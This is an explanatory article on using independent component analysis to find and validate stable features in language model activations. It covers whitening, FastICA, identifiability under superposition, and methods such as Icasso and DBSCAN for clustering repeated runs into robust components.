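# Finding and validating stable features in neural network activations with independent component analysis

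## What is being extracted from a network, and why can the answer change between runs?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for separating a mixture of signals into the sources that produced it. Neuroscientists use it to separate heartbeats and eye movements from brain recordings, and biologists use it to find groups of genes that switch on and off together. Researchers have also applied it to artificial neural networks, where the mixture is the set of numbers a network computes internally and they hope the sources are the concepts it represents. ICA usually starts from a random point, so two runs on the same data can return different sources. Researchers usually deal with this by running it many times and keeping the sources that recur.

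### Activations, directions and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Stacking these lists gives an activation matrix, with one row per token position and one column per number. These matrices can be very long. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) fitted ICA to activations from three fairly small language models, using one million token positions for each layer. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used 8 billion rows from one layer, each with only 512 numbers.

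A direction in this space is a list of weights, one per column. A token's projection, or score, measures how strongly its activation points along a direction. It is the sum of the activation's numbers, each multiplied by its weight. For example, in a layer with three columns, a token with activation (2, 1, 5) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). A token with activation (4, −3, 5) scores lower, at 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0, even though its value in the first column is higher.

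A feature is any direction or unit in activation space that someone proposes as a meaningful part of what the network represents. There are stricter definitions, but none is generally accepted. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three and tentatively favoured defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature both predict a concept and causally affect its expression. The loose definition is more useful for asking whether a method has found anything at all, because calling its output a feature in the strict sense already assumes that it has.

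The idea that features are directions is an assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers have supported it by adding single directions to models' activations and changing their behaviour in targeted ways. However, some concepts occupy a curved surface or several interacting subspaces. Even when adding a direction changes behaviour as intended, that direction may be one of several structures in the network that carry the same concept.

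### Why not read the neurons one at a time?

In many layers the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and researchers call the columns of such a layer neurons. Some neurons stand for one thing, but others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

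There is no reason to study single columns in other parts of a network, where the choice of columns is arbitrary. One example is the residual stream, the running sum that passes information between layers in a transformer, the standard design for language models. One could apply a random invertible transformation to its activations, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but has completely different columns. Elhage and colleagues make this point about word embeddings, which have the same property.

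The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training a small network to store five features in two dimensions and varying how often each feature was present. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones along perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

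Features arranged this way interfere with each other. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, its projection onto either neighbour is cos 72°, or about 0.31, even though the neighbour is inactive. Its projection onto each of the two farther features is about −0.81. A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the negative values, but the 0.31 remains as noise. If features are rare, two of them are seldom active at once, and the network can tolerate the noise. Large networks can fit many more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

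Nobody has established that superposition explains polysemantic neurons in large language models. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

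Classical ICA returns at most as many components as the activations have dimensions. If a layer with 512 dimensions holds several thousand features, ICA can return only some of them.

### Three rules for choosing directions

Infinitely many directions pass through any activation space, so each method needs a rule for preferring some over others.

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by variance. The activations vary most along the first direction, and each later direction has the most remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. The calculation has no random start, so the same data give the same directions every time. The right angles are a drawback, since features in superposition cannot all be perpendicular. High variance is also a poor guide to meaning. Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than most alternatives on recent tests of detecting concepts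 and steering behaviour.

ICA ranks directions by the shape of their scores. Scores along an arbitrary direction tend towards a Gaussian (a bell curve), while scores along a direction that represents citations should be close to zero on nearly every token and large on a few. ICA first whitens the data, so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and then rotates the axes until the scores are as far from Gaussian as possible. One common measure of that distance is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and large for heavy tails. For example, suppose one direction scores 10 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, while another follows a bell curve with variance 1. The first has a variance of only 0.1, so PCA ranks it below the second. But its excess kurtosis is about 995, compared with 0 for the second, so ICA ranks it far higher.

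A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a long list of feature strengths *z*, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, called the dictionary. In the basic version, training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance. The dictionary can be larger than the space it describes, which is the main advantage if superposition is real. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features for their 512 neurons and trained others with up to 131,072. SAEs have become the standard tool, but they too start from random weights, and according to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half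 of the features stay the same when the seed changes.

### Three reasons for runs to disagree

A run is one fit from a new random starting point, set by a number called the seed. When two runs return different components, the remedy depends on the cause. *ICASSO* (Himberg and Hyvärinen, 2003) distinguishes three causes.

One reason the answer can change between runs is that ICA starts from a random point. It improves its directions step by step and can stop at a solution that is better than any nearby but not the best overall. Another start may lead to a better one. This problem comes from the search, so a better search algorithm would fix it.

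The answer can also change with the sample of data. A million tokens are a small part of all the text a model could process, and a different million would give slightly different statistics. Researchers measure this effect with the bootstrap. They draw rows from the matrix at random, with repeats allowed, until they have a new matrix of the same size, and then fit again. More data reduces this kind of disagreement.

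The last cause is that the data may not determine a single answer. Real data never follow the ICA model exactly, and Himberg and Hyvärinen note that several solutions may then be equally good, in which case the components are "simply not well-defined". The simplest example is a round, bell-shaped cloud of points, which every pair of perpendicular axes describes equally well. Superposition can also create this ambiguity. Suppose that five equally common and equally strong features are arranged in a regular pentagon. ICA can return only two axes for a plane, and rotating the plane by 72 degrees leaves the data unchanged, so at least four other pairs of axes are as good as the pair it returns. Neither a better search nor more data would resolve the ambiguity.

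When ICA is restarted on the same data, runs can disagree because some got stuck at a worse solution or because the data don't clearly favor one solution. Comparing the runs' scores on ICA's measure of non-Gaussianity can separate these causes. If the runs that disagree have clearly different scores, some of them got stuck, but if the scores are nearly equal, the data are probably the cause.

### A result can recur and still be worthless

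Stability is how closely a result recurs when the seed or the data sample changes. Validity is whether a recurring result reflects something that the network represents or uses. Stability is some evidence of validity, since a component that appears in only one run out of a hundred is a poor candidate for a real feature. But a stable result isn't necessarily valid. For example, PCA gives the same result across seeds because it has no seed, so this stability is not evidence that its components are valid.

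If one token in a dataset of a million is corrupted, its activation may be thousands of times larger than any other. Along the direction of that activation, 999,999 scores are close to zero and one is enormous. The excess kurtosis is nearly a million, about as high as a million rows allow, so ICA will return this direction whatever the seed, even though the component describes only one bad row. Resampling often misses the problem, because a bootstrap sample omits any given row only about 37% of the time, and the component would still appear in about 63% of the resampled runs.

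The corrupted token is invented, but language models do produce tokens with unusually large activations. Liu and Han found that these outliers disturb ICA, so they rescaled every row to the same length before fitting.

Himberg and Hyvärinen found that some of the most repeatable components in their data did not come from the brain. They ran ICA 15 times on a two-minute recording of the magnetic field around a person's head, asked for 20 components each time, and ranked the results by how tightly they recurred. The two most reliable components were eye movements, the third was the heartbeat, and the seventh was a digital watch. These were all real signals, correctly separated, but a researcher who took them for brain activity would have made the same mistake in every run. The fourth component recurred just as dependably in repeated experiments, but its stability did not show what it was, and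 they had no explanation for it.

### The procedure in outline

The approach that answers these problems comes from two fields outside AI. Himberg and Hyvärinen wrote their software, Icasso, with brain imaging as the test case. It repeats ICA and clusters the results, then leaves the user to judge the clusters from a plot. Biologists studying gene expression, which is how active each gene is under given conditions, turned this into a routine with fixed rules. An early large example is the work on the gut bacterium *E. coli* by Sastry, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *The Escherichia coli transcriptome mostly consists of independently regulated modules*. The fuller workflow in Sastry, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *iModulonMiner and PyModulon*, runs in this order:

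1. Repeat. Run ICA many times, with a new seed each time. Icasso can also resample the data between runs.
2. Cluster. Pool the components from all the runs and group those that are nearly identical, ignoring differences of sign. Keep a group only if it has at least half as many members as there were runs. The centre of such a group is a robust component.
3. Cut off. A component gives every gene a weight, and most of the weights are close to zero. A sparsity cutoff decides which ones are large enough to count, and the genes that remain form a module.
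4. Test. Compare the modules with evidence that played no part in finding them.

Biology has the advantage in the fourth step. For the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the 2024 workflow produced 72 modules, and 52 of them matched the effects of known gene regulators. Language models have no comparable catalogue of known mechanisms, so tests on them have to rely on other evidence, such as null controls, which repeat the analysis on data or a network that lacks the claimed structure, and experiments that alter a component and observe how the model behaves.

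The third step does not carry over directly either. In the gene studies, ICA makes the weights across genes non-Gaussian, so a few genes naturally stand out. In Liu and Han's set-up, ICA makes the scores across tokens non-Gaussian, so the literal counterpart of a gene module would be a short list of tokens. Getting a list of neurons requires applying a cutoff to the direction's weights, which that version of ICA does not push towards zero.

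## How does independent component analysis choose its directions, and when is the choice unique?

ICA assumes a model of how the data arose. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces the model with an example of two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on the microphone's distance from each person. The goal is to recover the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights. In a network, the columns of the activation matrix correspond to the microphones, and the features we hope to find correspond to the voices.

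The model for one observation is *x* = *As*, where *x* is a list of *d* measurements, *s* is the list of source strengths, and *A* is the mixing matrix. Each column of *A* holds one source's contribution to the *d* measurements. Placing all the observations side by side gives *X* = *AS*, where *X* and *S* each have one column per observation. If the observations are tokens, *X* is the transpose of the activation matrix.

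The basic model has no noise and a square, invertible *A*. It also assumes that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. ICA looks for an unmixing matrix *W*, the inverse of *A*, and computes *S* = *WX*.

Because *A* and *S* are both unknown, no amount of data can determine the scale, sign or order of the sources. *X* stays the same if we double a source and halve its column of *A*, flip the sign of both, or reorder the sources and the columns of *A* in the same way. By convention, every source has variance 1, which fixes the scale but not the signs or order.

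### Centring and whitening

ICA simplifies the data in two steps before searching for directions. Centring subtracts the mean from each measurement. Whitening then multiplies every observation by *ED*^(−1/2)*E*ᵀ, where the columns of *E* are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix (the PCA directions) and *D* holds the variances along them.

After whitening, the remaining mixing matrix is orthogonal, which means it is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. For 512 measurements, this reduces the unknowns from 512² = 262,144 matrix entries to 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 free angles. Hyvärinen and Oja describe whitening as solving half of the problem.

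Whitening solves only half of the problem, because uncorrelated measurements may still be dependent. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair of numbers that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. The correlation is zero, but if the first number is 1, the second must be 0. Whitening uses only means, variances and correlations, which are the same for every rotation of whitened data. ICA chooses a rotation using statistical structure that these measures don't capture. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, found plenty of this structure in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The ICA axes were far less Gaussian than the PCA axes of the same whitened data.

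### Why the least Gaussian direction is a source

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent variables tends towards a Gaussian under certain conditions, so a mixture of sources should look more Gaussian than a single source. If independent sources with variance 1 have excess kurtoses κ₁, κ₂ and so on, and a direction gives them weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, whose squares add up to 1, then the excess kurtosis of the scores is *w*₁⁴κ₁ + *w*₂⁴κ₂ + … A direction that mixes *m* sources of kurtosis κ equally therefore has scores with a kurtosis of only κ/*m*. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that the absolute kurtosis of the scores is largest when all the weight is on a single source whose kurtosis is furthest from zero.

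A small example shows the whole procedure. Take two independent sources with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, heavy tails and an excess kurtosis of 3. Mix them into two measurements:

*x*₁ = 2.2*s*₁ − 0.4*s*₂

*x*₂ = 2*s*₁ + *s*₂

Both measurements have variance 5, and their correlation is 0.8. PCA would return the two diagonals, at 45 and 135 degrees, with variances 9 and 1. The columns of *A* point at about 42 and 112 degrees, so no pair of perpendicular axes can match them.

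Whitening gives two new measurements:

*z*₁ = (2*x*₁ − *x*₂)/3 = 0.8*s*₁ − 0.6*s*₂

*z*₂ = (2*x*₂ − *x*₁)/3 = 0.6*s*₁ + 0.8*s*₂

These are uncorrelated, but each still mixes both sources. The source directions are now perpendicular, at 36.9 and 126.9 degrees, so only one angle remains to be found. The table gives the excess kurtosis of the scores at several angles, first for the two Laplace sources and then for the same mixture with Gaussian sources.

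| Angle | Weight on *s*₁ | Weight on *s*₂ | Both Laplace | *s*₁ Laplace, *s*₂ Gaussian | Both Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.80 | −0.60 | 1.62 | 1.23 | 0 |
| 20° | 0.96 | −0.29 | 2.54 | 2.52 | 0 |
| 36.9° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.92 | 0.39 | 2.22 | 2.15 | 0 |
| 81.9° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 126.9° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

With two Laplace sources, kurtosis peaks at the two true angles and is lowest halfway between them. With one Laplace and one Gaussian source, kurtosis peaks only at the Laplace source's angle, but the Gaussian source must lie at right angles to it, so ICA finds both. With two Gaussian sources, kurtosis is zero at every angle. A better measure of non-Gaussianity wouldn't help, because whitened Gaussian data form a round cloud whose projections have the same distribution at every angle.

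### The FastICA algorithm

Trying every angle is infeasible in 512 dimensions, so FastICA, the algorithm Hyvärinen and Oja describe, starts from a random direction and improves it step by step. It usually replaces kurtosis with a measure that is less sensitive to extreme values. Kurtosis averages the fourth powers of the scores, so a single score of 1,000 adds 10¹² to the sum. The log-cosh measure averages log cosh(*y*), where *y* is the score, so the same score adds only about 999. This average is about 0.37 for a Gaussian and about 0.34 for a Laplace distribution, both with variance 1. FastICA looks for directions where the average is as far as possible above or below the Gaussian value.

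For whitened data *z* and a direction *w* of length 1, one round goes as follows:

1. Compute *w*⁺ = E[*z* tanh(*w*ᵀ*z*)] − E[1 − tanh²(*w*ᵀ*z*)] *w*, where E is the average over all observations.
2. Divide *w*⁺ by its length to get the new direction.
3. Stop if the old and new directions are nearly the same, which means that their dot product is close to 1 or −1. Otherwise repeat.

The function tanh appears because it is the slope of log cosh. Hyvärinen and Oja derive the update as an approximation to Newton's method, which sets the step size from the function's curvature, so the user doesn't have to choose one.

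The update is easiest to follow with kurtosis as the measure, because the averages then have a simple form. Each round cubes the direction's weight on each source, multiplies it by that source's kurtosis, and rescales the direction to unit length. In the two-source example, a search that starts at 0 degrees has weights of 0.8 and −0.6. Their cubes are 0.512 and −0.216, which rescale to 0.92 and −0.39. The angle to the first source shrinks from 36.9 degrees to 22.9, then 4.3, then 0.02. A start more than 45 degrees from the first source would lead to the second, so even in this ideal case the seed can decide which source is found first.

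To find several components, FastICA has to keep its directions from converging to the same source. It can find them one at a time and remove from each new direction any overlap with the earlier ones, but then an error in an early component carries over into the later ones. It can also update all the directions together and make them perpendicular to each other after every round, which treats all components alike.

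The user decides what counts as "nearly the same". One log-cosh FastICA program on PhysioNet, an archive of medical data and software, has a default tolerance of 0.0001 and stops after 200 rounds even if it hasn't met that tolerance. When ICA is fitted to language model activations, a few components that converge slowly can prevent the whole fit from meeting such a rule, so Liu and Han loosened theirs.

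### When the answer is unique

Pierre Comon stated the central theorem in 1994. Suppose that *x* = *As*, where *A* is invertible and the sources in *s* are independent and non-constant, with at most one Gaussian. Then any matrix *W* that makes the components of *Wx* independent recovers the sources, except for their order, sign and scale. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) applies the theorem to concept-based explanations of trained models, with the model's embedding as *x* and the concepts as *s*. Under the same conditions, any linear transformation of the embedding that makes its components independent recovers the concepts.

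The theorem requires sources that are not Gaussian, which is a weaker condition than nonzero excess kurtosis. Forré gives the example of a source that is 0 two thirds of the time and otherwise +*a* or −*a* with equal probability. Its excess kurtosis is zero, but it isn't Gaussian because it takes only three values. Two such sources satisfy the theorem, but a search that uses only kurtosis can't find them, so uniqueness doesn't guarantee that a particular algorithm will find the answer.

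If several sources are Gaussian, only those sources can't be uniquely recovered. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that one can remix the Gaussian components with each other and leave the rest unchanged. Pendse, Borsook and Becerra (2011) state in *A simple and objective method for reproducible resting state network (RSN) detection* that, for brain scans with Gaussian noise, the columns of *A* that belong to non-Gaussian sources are still unique up to order and scale.

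Suppose that a layer with 512 dimensions contains 100 strongly non-Gaussian sources and 412 Gaussian ones. If ICA is set to return 512 components, the data determine only 100 of them. The other 412 are an arbitrary set of axes for the remaining 412-dimensional space. That space is fixed, because in whitened data it consists of everything at right angles to the 100 non-Gaussian sources. Two runs can therefore find the same space but have no axes in common within it. Comparing individual components would show only that the axes differ, so it is worth comparing the spaces that groups of components span as well.

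### Nearly Gaussian directions and limited data

Real activations are unlikely to be exactly Gaussian in any direction. According to the theorem, even slightly non-Gaussian sources have unique directions, but this assumes the distribution is known exactly. With a finite sample, the peaks that mark the sources may be smaller than the sampling error.

For two equal sources of kurtosis κ, the score falls from κ at the true angle to κ/2 at the worst one. This gap is 1.5 for the Laplace sources, but 0.005 if κ is 0.01. The kurtosis of a Gaussian sample of *n* independent observations has a standard error of about √(24/*n*), which is 0.0049 for a million observations, so the real peak would be about as high as the peaks produced by sampling noise. The problem is worse in practice because tokens from the same document aren't independent, and because a search through hundreds of dimensions picks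 out the highest of these random peaks.

These bumps can make a result look more stable than it is. They depend on the sample, so restarts with new seeds on the same sample may keep returning to the same bump, but a new sample moves the bumps. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence for a component whose scores are close to Gaussian, and resampling is a harder test.

Local optima also make ICA results vary. Hyvärinen and Oja note that when the ICA model holds exactly, *n* sources give 2*n* local maxima, two per source because the sign is free, so every maximum is a correct answer. Harmful optima come from limited data and from data that don't fit the model. Pendse and colleagues give other reasons why results differ. Gaussian noise corrupts the recovered source values even when *A* is known exactly, and requesting too many components can split one source into two similar ones.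 Different measures of non-Gaussianity can also favour different solutions.

Of ICA's assumptions, independence is the one a language model is most likely to violate, since many features of text exclude each other or occur together. Hyvärinen and Oja note that if the ICA model is false, ICA still returns the most non-Gaussian directions, but these are no longer guaranteed to be sources. For example, two features might never occur together, with each active on the same fraction of tokens and equally often positive and negative. If each is active on half the tokens, this is the four-point example from above, and the absolute kurtosis is 1 along each feature and 2 along the diagonals between them. ICA would return the diagonals, which are in fact independent of each other. If each feature is active on fewer than a quarter of the tokens, absolute kurtosis is higher along the features, so ICA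 would return them instead. Rare features are therefore fairly safe from this error, unlike common ones. Researchers can also measure how much dependence remains between the components after fitting.

### Tokens or neurons as observations

The equation *X* = *AS* can be applied to the same activations with two different choices of what counts as an observation, and the choice determines which matrix contains the result.

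| | Tokens as observations | Neurons as observations |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of *X* | neurons × tokens | tokens × neurons |
| One row of *S* | a score for every token | a weight for every neuron |
| One column of *A* | a direction in activation space | a strength for every token |
| What ICA makes non-Gaussian | the scores across the text | the weights across the neurons |
| What a cutoff on a row of *S* leaves | a list of tokens | a module of neurons |

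Liu and Han treat each token as an observation, so a component is a direction with scores that show where in the text it is active. Yamagiwa and colleagues do the same with words, but they write the equation as *S* = *XB* because their *X* has one row per word.

In this set-up, each component has two directions, which are easy to confuse. Liu and Han call the unmixing matrix the reading map, because it turns an activation into scores, and its (pseudo)inverse the writing map, because it turns scores back into an activation. In the two-source example, the score for *s*₁ is (*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂)/3, so its reading direction is at about 22 degrees. Adding one unit of *s*₁ changes the measurements by (2.2, 2), so its writing direction is at about 42 degrees. The reading direction is the right one for detecting a component, and the writing direction is the right one for adding it to the model's activations.

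Brain imaging researchers usually make the opposite choice. Pendse and colleagues arrange a scan as a table of time points by voxels (small blocks of brain volume) and treat each voxel as an observation, so each row of *S* is a map of the brain. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, applied this layout to language models, with neurons in place of voxels. They used CanICA, a variant of ICA from brain imaging, and ran it separately on each layer, with 40 text samples at a time and 128 components per run. They then applied a cutoff to each row of *S* to get a set of neurons. They note that conventional ICA would have put the same networks of neurons in *A*. Gene expression studies also use this layout, with genes as the observations, which is why a cutoff suits their components so well.

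Taking neurons as observations has two drawbacks. The first is that there are far fewer neurons than tokens. Liu and colleagues mention LLaMA models with 11,008 neurons in a layer, which by the formula above gives a standard error of kurtosis of about 0.05, roughly ten times as large as for a million tokens. The second is that the method depends on the columns being meaningful units. When tokens are the observations, an invertible transformation of the columns, such as the one that leaves a model's behaviour unchanged in the residual stream, changes *A* but not the scores *S*. When neurons are the observations, the same transformation mixes the rows of *S*, so the result changes. This orientation therefore makes sense for layers with real neurons, like the ones Liu and colleagues studied, but much less sense for the residual stream.

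### More features than dimensions

Ordinary ICA can't return more components than dimensions because the components are perpendicular in whitened data, and a space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* perpendicular directions. If a layer holds more than *d* features in superposition, *A* has more columns than rows, so no matrix *W* can undo it and Comon's theorem doesn't apply.

When there are more sources than measurements, the data may still determine the directions of the features. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) cites a theorem that the columns of *A* are unique up to order and scale if no source is Gaussian and no two columns lie on the same line. Finding the columns requires other algorithms, however, and knowing *A* would not be enough to recover the strengths of the sources. Five unknown strengths, for example, can't be calculated from two measurements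 without a further assumption, such as the sparse autoencoder's assumption that most strengths are zero.

Under superposition, the components that ordinary ICA finds depend on how the features are arranged. For example, the toy network of Elhage and colleagues has two pairs of opposite features. If the features are independent, ICA can find both axes, but each component merges two features, one at the positive end and one at the negative end. This is a good reason to inspect both ends of a component, as Liu and Han do when necessary.

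The problem is worse for the pentagon, where kurtosis can be the same in every direction. If the five features are independent and equally strong, each with kurtosis κ, the formula for mixtures gives 0.3κ at every angle. Kurtosis is then as uninformative as it was for two Gaussian sources, even though the five directions are unique by the theorem for extra sources. If κ is 100, every direction in the plane has a kurtosis of 30, so high kurtosis doesn't show that a direction is a feature.

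Large layers are probably less symmetrical. Suppose 4,096 independent and equally strong features, each with a kurtosis of 1,000, point in random directions in 512 dimensions. A direction along one of the features then scores about 13, while a random direction scores about 0.7. The features stand out, but ICA can return only 512 components, and these must be perpendicular in the whitened data, where the features are not perpendicular. Runs from different seeds can therefore select different features, even if every component lies close to a real one.

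## How are many runs combined into one set of stable components, and how many components should there be?

To combine runs, researchers first have to match components across them. ICA does not fix the order or sign of its components, so component 7 in one run may appear as component 212 in the next, with its sign flipped. It may also be slightly rotated, split in two, or missing. Clustering can handle all of these cases because it requires only a measure of similarity between each pair of components.

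Himberg and Hyvärinen use the absolute correlation between the two components' scores, which treats a component and its negative as the same. The correlations can be computed without the scores, as the entries of *W*Σ*W*ᵀ, where *W* holds the unmixing rows from all the runs and Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. For a layer with 512 columns, a 512 × 512 covariance matrix replaces a million scores per component.

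Leaving out the covariance matrix can give the wrong similarity. In the two-source example, the scores for *s*₁ and *s*₂ are uncorrelated, but their writing directions are about 70 degrees apart, so using the cosine between those directions would give a similarity of 0.35. In whitened data, the correlation between two components' scores equals the cosine of the angle between their directions. FastICA makes the components of one run perpendicular in whitened data, so the similarity between them is always zero.

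### How Icasso forms clusters

Himberg and Hyvärinen's software, Icasso, works as follows:

1. Run FastICA many times with the same settings. The user can change the random start between runs, draw a bootstrap sample of the data, or do both.
2. Pool the components. For example, 15 runs with 20 components each give 300.
3. Compute the absolute correlation |*r*| for every pair, and use 1 − |*r*| as the distance between them.
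4. Put every component in a cluster of its own. Then merge the two clusters whose members are most similar on average, and repeat until the chosen number of clusters remains.
5. Rank the clusters by a quality index, and take one component from each.

The merging rule in step 4 is called average linkage, and Himberg and Hyvärinen preferred it to two alternatives. Single linkage uses only the closest pair of members and is reportedly more sensitive to noise. Complete linkage uses only the most distant pair, and in their tests it joined clusters inconsistently when they asked for fewer clusters than the data had dimensions.

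The user decides how many clusters to keep. According to Aalto University's *Icasso documentation*, the default is the number of dimensions in the data, after any reduction by PCA. Himberg and Hyvärinen also tried five indices meant to find the natural number of clusters. On their brain recording, with 20 components per run, three of the indices gave 9, 12 and 21 clusters. The other two gave 2 in every experiment. They concluded that such indices should only supplement the user's inspection.

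In step 5, Icasso returns the centrotype of each cluster, which is the member with the greatest total similarity to the others. Because the centrotypes come from different runs, they are usually not exactly perpendicular in whitened data. A user who needs perpendicular axes has to adjust them afterwards.

Pooling also limits how many runs and components are practical. The documentation, last updated in 2010, gives a practical limit of 1,000 to 2,000 pooled components. It suggests 50 runs when each returns 15 components, for a total of 750. A hundred runs with 512 components each would produce 51,200 components and about 1.3 billion pairs.

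### The quality index and clusters of one

Icasso puts every component into some cluster, even if only one run returned it. The quality index is supposed to separate the good clusters from the leftovers. For a cluster with *n* members and *m* components outside it, the index is

*I*q = (1/*n*²) Σ |*r*ᵢⱼ| − (1/*nm*) Σ |*r*ᵢₖ|

The first sum runs over all pairs of members *i* and *j*, and the second over all pairs of a member *i* and a component *k* outside the cluster. The index is therefore the mean similarity within the cluster minus the mean similarity between its members and all other components. It is close to 1 if the members are nearly identical and have almost no similarity to components outside the cluster.

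Dividing by *n*² means that the average includes each component's similarity to itself, which is 1. If different members have a mean correlation of *r*, the first term is therefore *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* instead of *r*. The difference is small for ten members, but for a single member the first term is always exactly 1.

The table shows the effect when the mean similarity to outsiders is 0.05.

| Cluster | Members | Mean correlation between different members | Index with self-pairs | Index without self-pairs |
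|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 10 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Loose | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Pair | 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Single component | 1 | none | 0.95 | undefined |

The single component has the highest index in the table, although it never recurred. Himberg and Hyvärinen's printed formula has this flaw, but their Icasso software avoids the worst case by returning "NaN" (not a number) for a cluster with one item, according to its function list. Another solution is to leave out the self-pairs. The function described in the manual page *Cluster.validity*, which computes a related stability index, does this by dividing by *n*(*n* − 1).

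The flaw matters for one of the few applications of Icasso to language. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, ran ICA ten times on 300-dimensional word embeddings for each of three languages and sorted each set of 3,000 components into 300 clusters. Their published version of the formula includes self-pairs. When they ranked the clusters, they saw a clear drop in the index after 0.8. They treated the clusters above that value as consistent, which gave 118 for English, 104 for Chinese and 64 for Japanese.

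If a program applies that formula literally, every cluster with only one component passes in this set-up. In whitened data, the 300 components of any other run form a complete set of perpendicular axes, so their squared correlations with the lone component add up to 1. Their absolute correlations then add up to at most √300, or about 17.3. The total over the nine other runs is at most 156, so the mean over the 2,999 components outside the cluster is at most 0.052, and the index is at least 0.948. A pair from only two of the ten runs would also pass if its two components correlated at slightly more than 0.7.

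The 118 English clusters may still be genuine, since a component that recurred in all ten runs would also pass. But the index can't distinguish such a cluster from one that contains a single component, and Li and colleagues don't report cluster sizes. Single-component clusters are a realistic possibility because, under average linkage, a component that resembles nothing else is among the last to merge. Publishing the number of runs behind each cluster would show which clusters recurred.

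### Fixed rules from gene expression research

The gene expression version, as described by McConn, Lamoureux and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal dimensionality selection for independent component analysis of transcriptomic data*, combines the runs in five steps:

1. Run FastICA 100 times with random seeds and a tolerance of 10⁻⁷.
2. Compute the distance 1 − |*ρ*| between all pairs of components, where *ρ* is the correlation between their gene weights.
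3. Cluster the components with an algorithm called DBSCAN, using a radius (epsilon) of 0.1 and a minimum of 50.
4. Flip signs so that the members of each cluster point the same way.
5. Average the members. The result, called the centroid, is the robust component.

DBSCAN groups components that lie in dense regions. A component is a core point if at least 50 components, including itself, lie within the radius around it. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, and any other component within the radius of a core point joins that point's cluster. DBSCAN discards the remaining components as noise. The user doesn't choose the number of clusters, and a component that appears in only a few runs has too few neighbours to form one.

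A distance of 0.1 means a correlation of 0.9, which is the cosine of an angle of about 26 degrees. Two components can therefore be neighbours even though they share only 81% of their variance.

Step 4 is necessary because step 2 ignores signs. Suppose a cluster has 97 members that are nearly identical except for sign, with 50 pointing one way and 47 the other. Without flipping signs, the average would be only about 3/97 as long as a typical member, and small differences between the members would make up much of what remained. McConn and colleagues choose one member as the reference and flip the others to match it.

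Averaging removes errors that differ from run to run. If two members typically correlate at 0.98 because each has its own small error, each correlates at about 0.99 with the direction they share, and the average of 97 members correlates with it at about 0.9999. Errors that all the runs share, such as those from fitting the same sample of data, remain in the average, so a centroid can vary very little and still point in the wrong direction.

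The number of robust components is usually smaller than the number requested. *iModulonDB* (Rychel, Decker and colleagues, 2020), an online database of bacterial gene modules, lists both numbers for three species.

| Species | Components requested | Robust components | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 200 | 92 | 46% |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 73 | 29 | 40% |
| *Bacillus subtilis* | 95 | 83 | 87% |

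Some studies repeat the whole process. Sastry, Dillon and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning of Bacterial Transcriptomes Reveals Responses Underlying Differential Antibiotic Susceptibility*, repeated it ten times, for a total of 1,000 fits, and kept only components that emerged every time. The repeats mainly affect borderline components. Suppose the copies of a component are nearly identical, so it passes a round if at least 50 of the 100 runs return it. A component with a 50% chance of appearing in any run passes one round about 54% of the time, but passes all ten only about 0.2% of the time. If it has a 60% chance of appearing, those rates are about 98% and 84%. The ten repeats therefore raise the cutoff from about half of the runs to somewhat more than half, and make it less dependent on luck.

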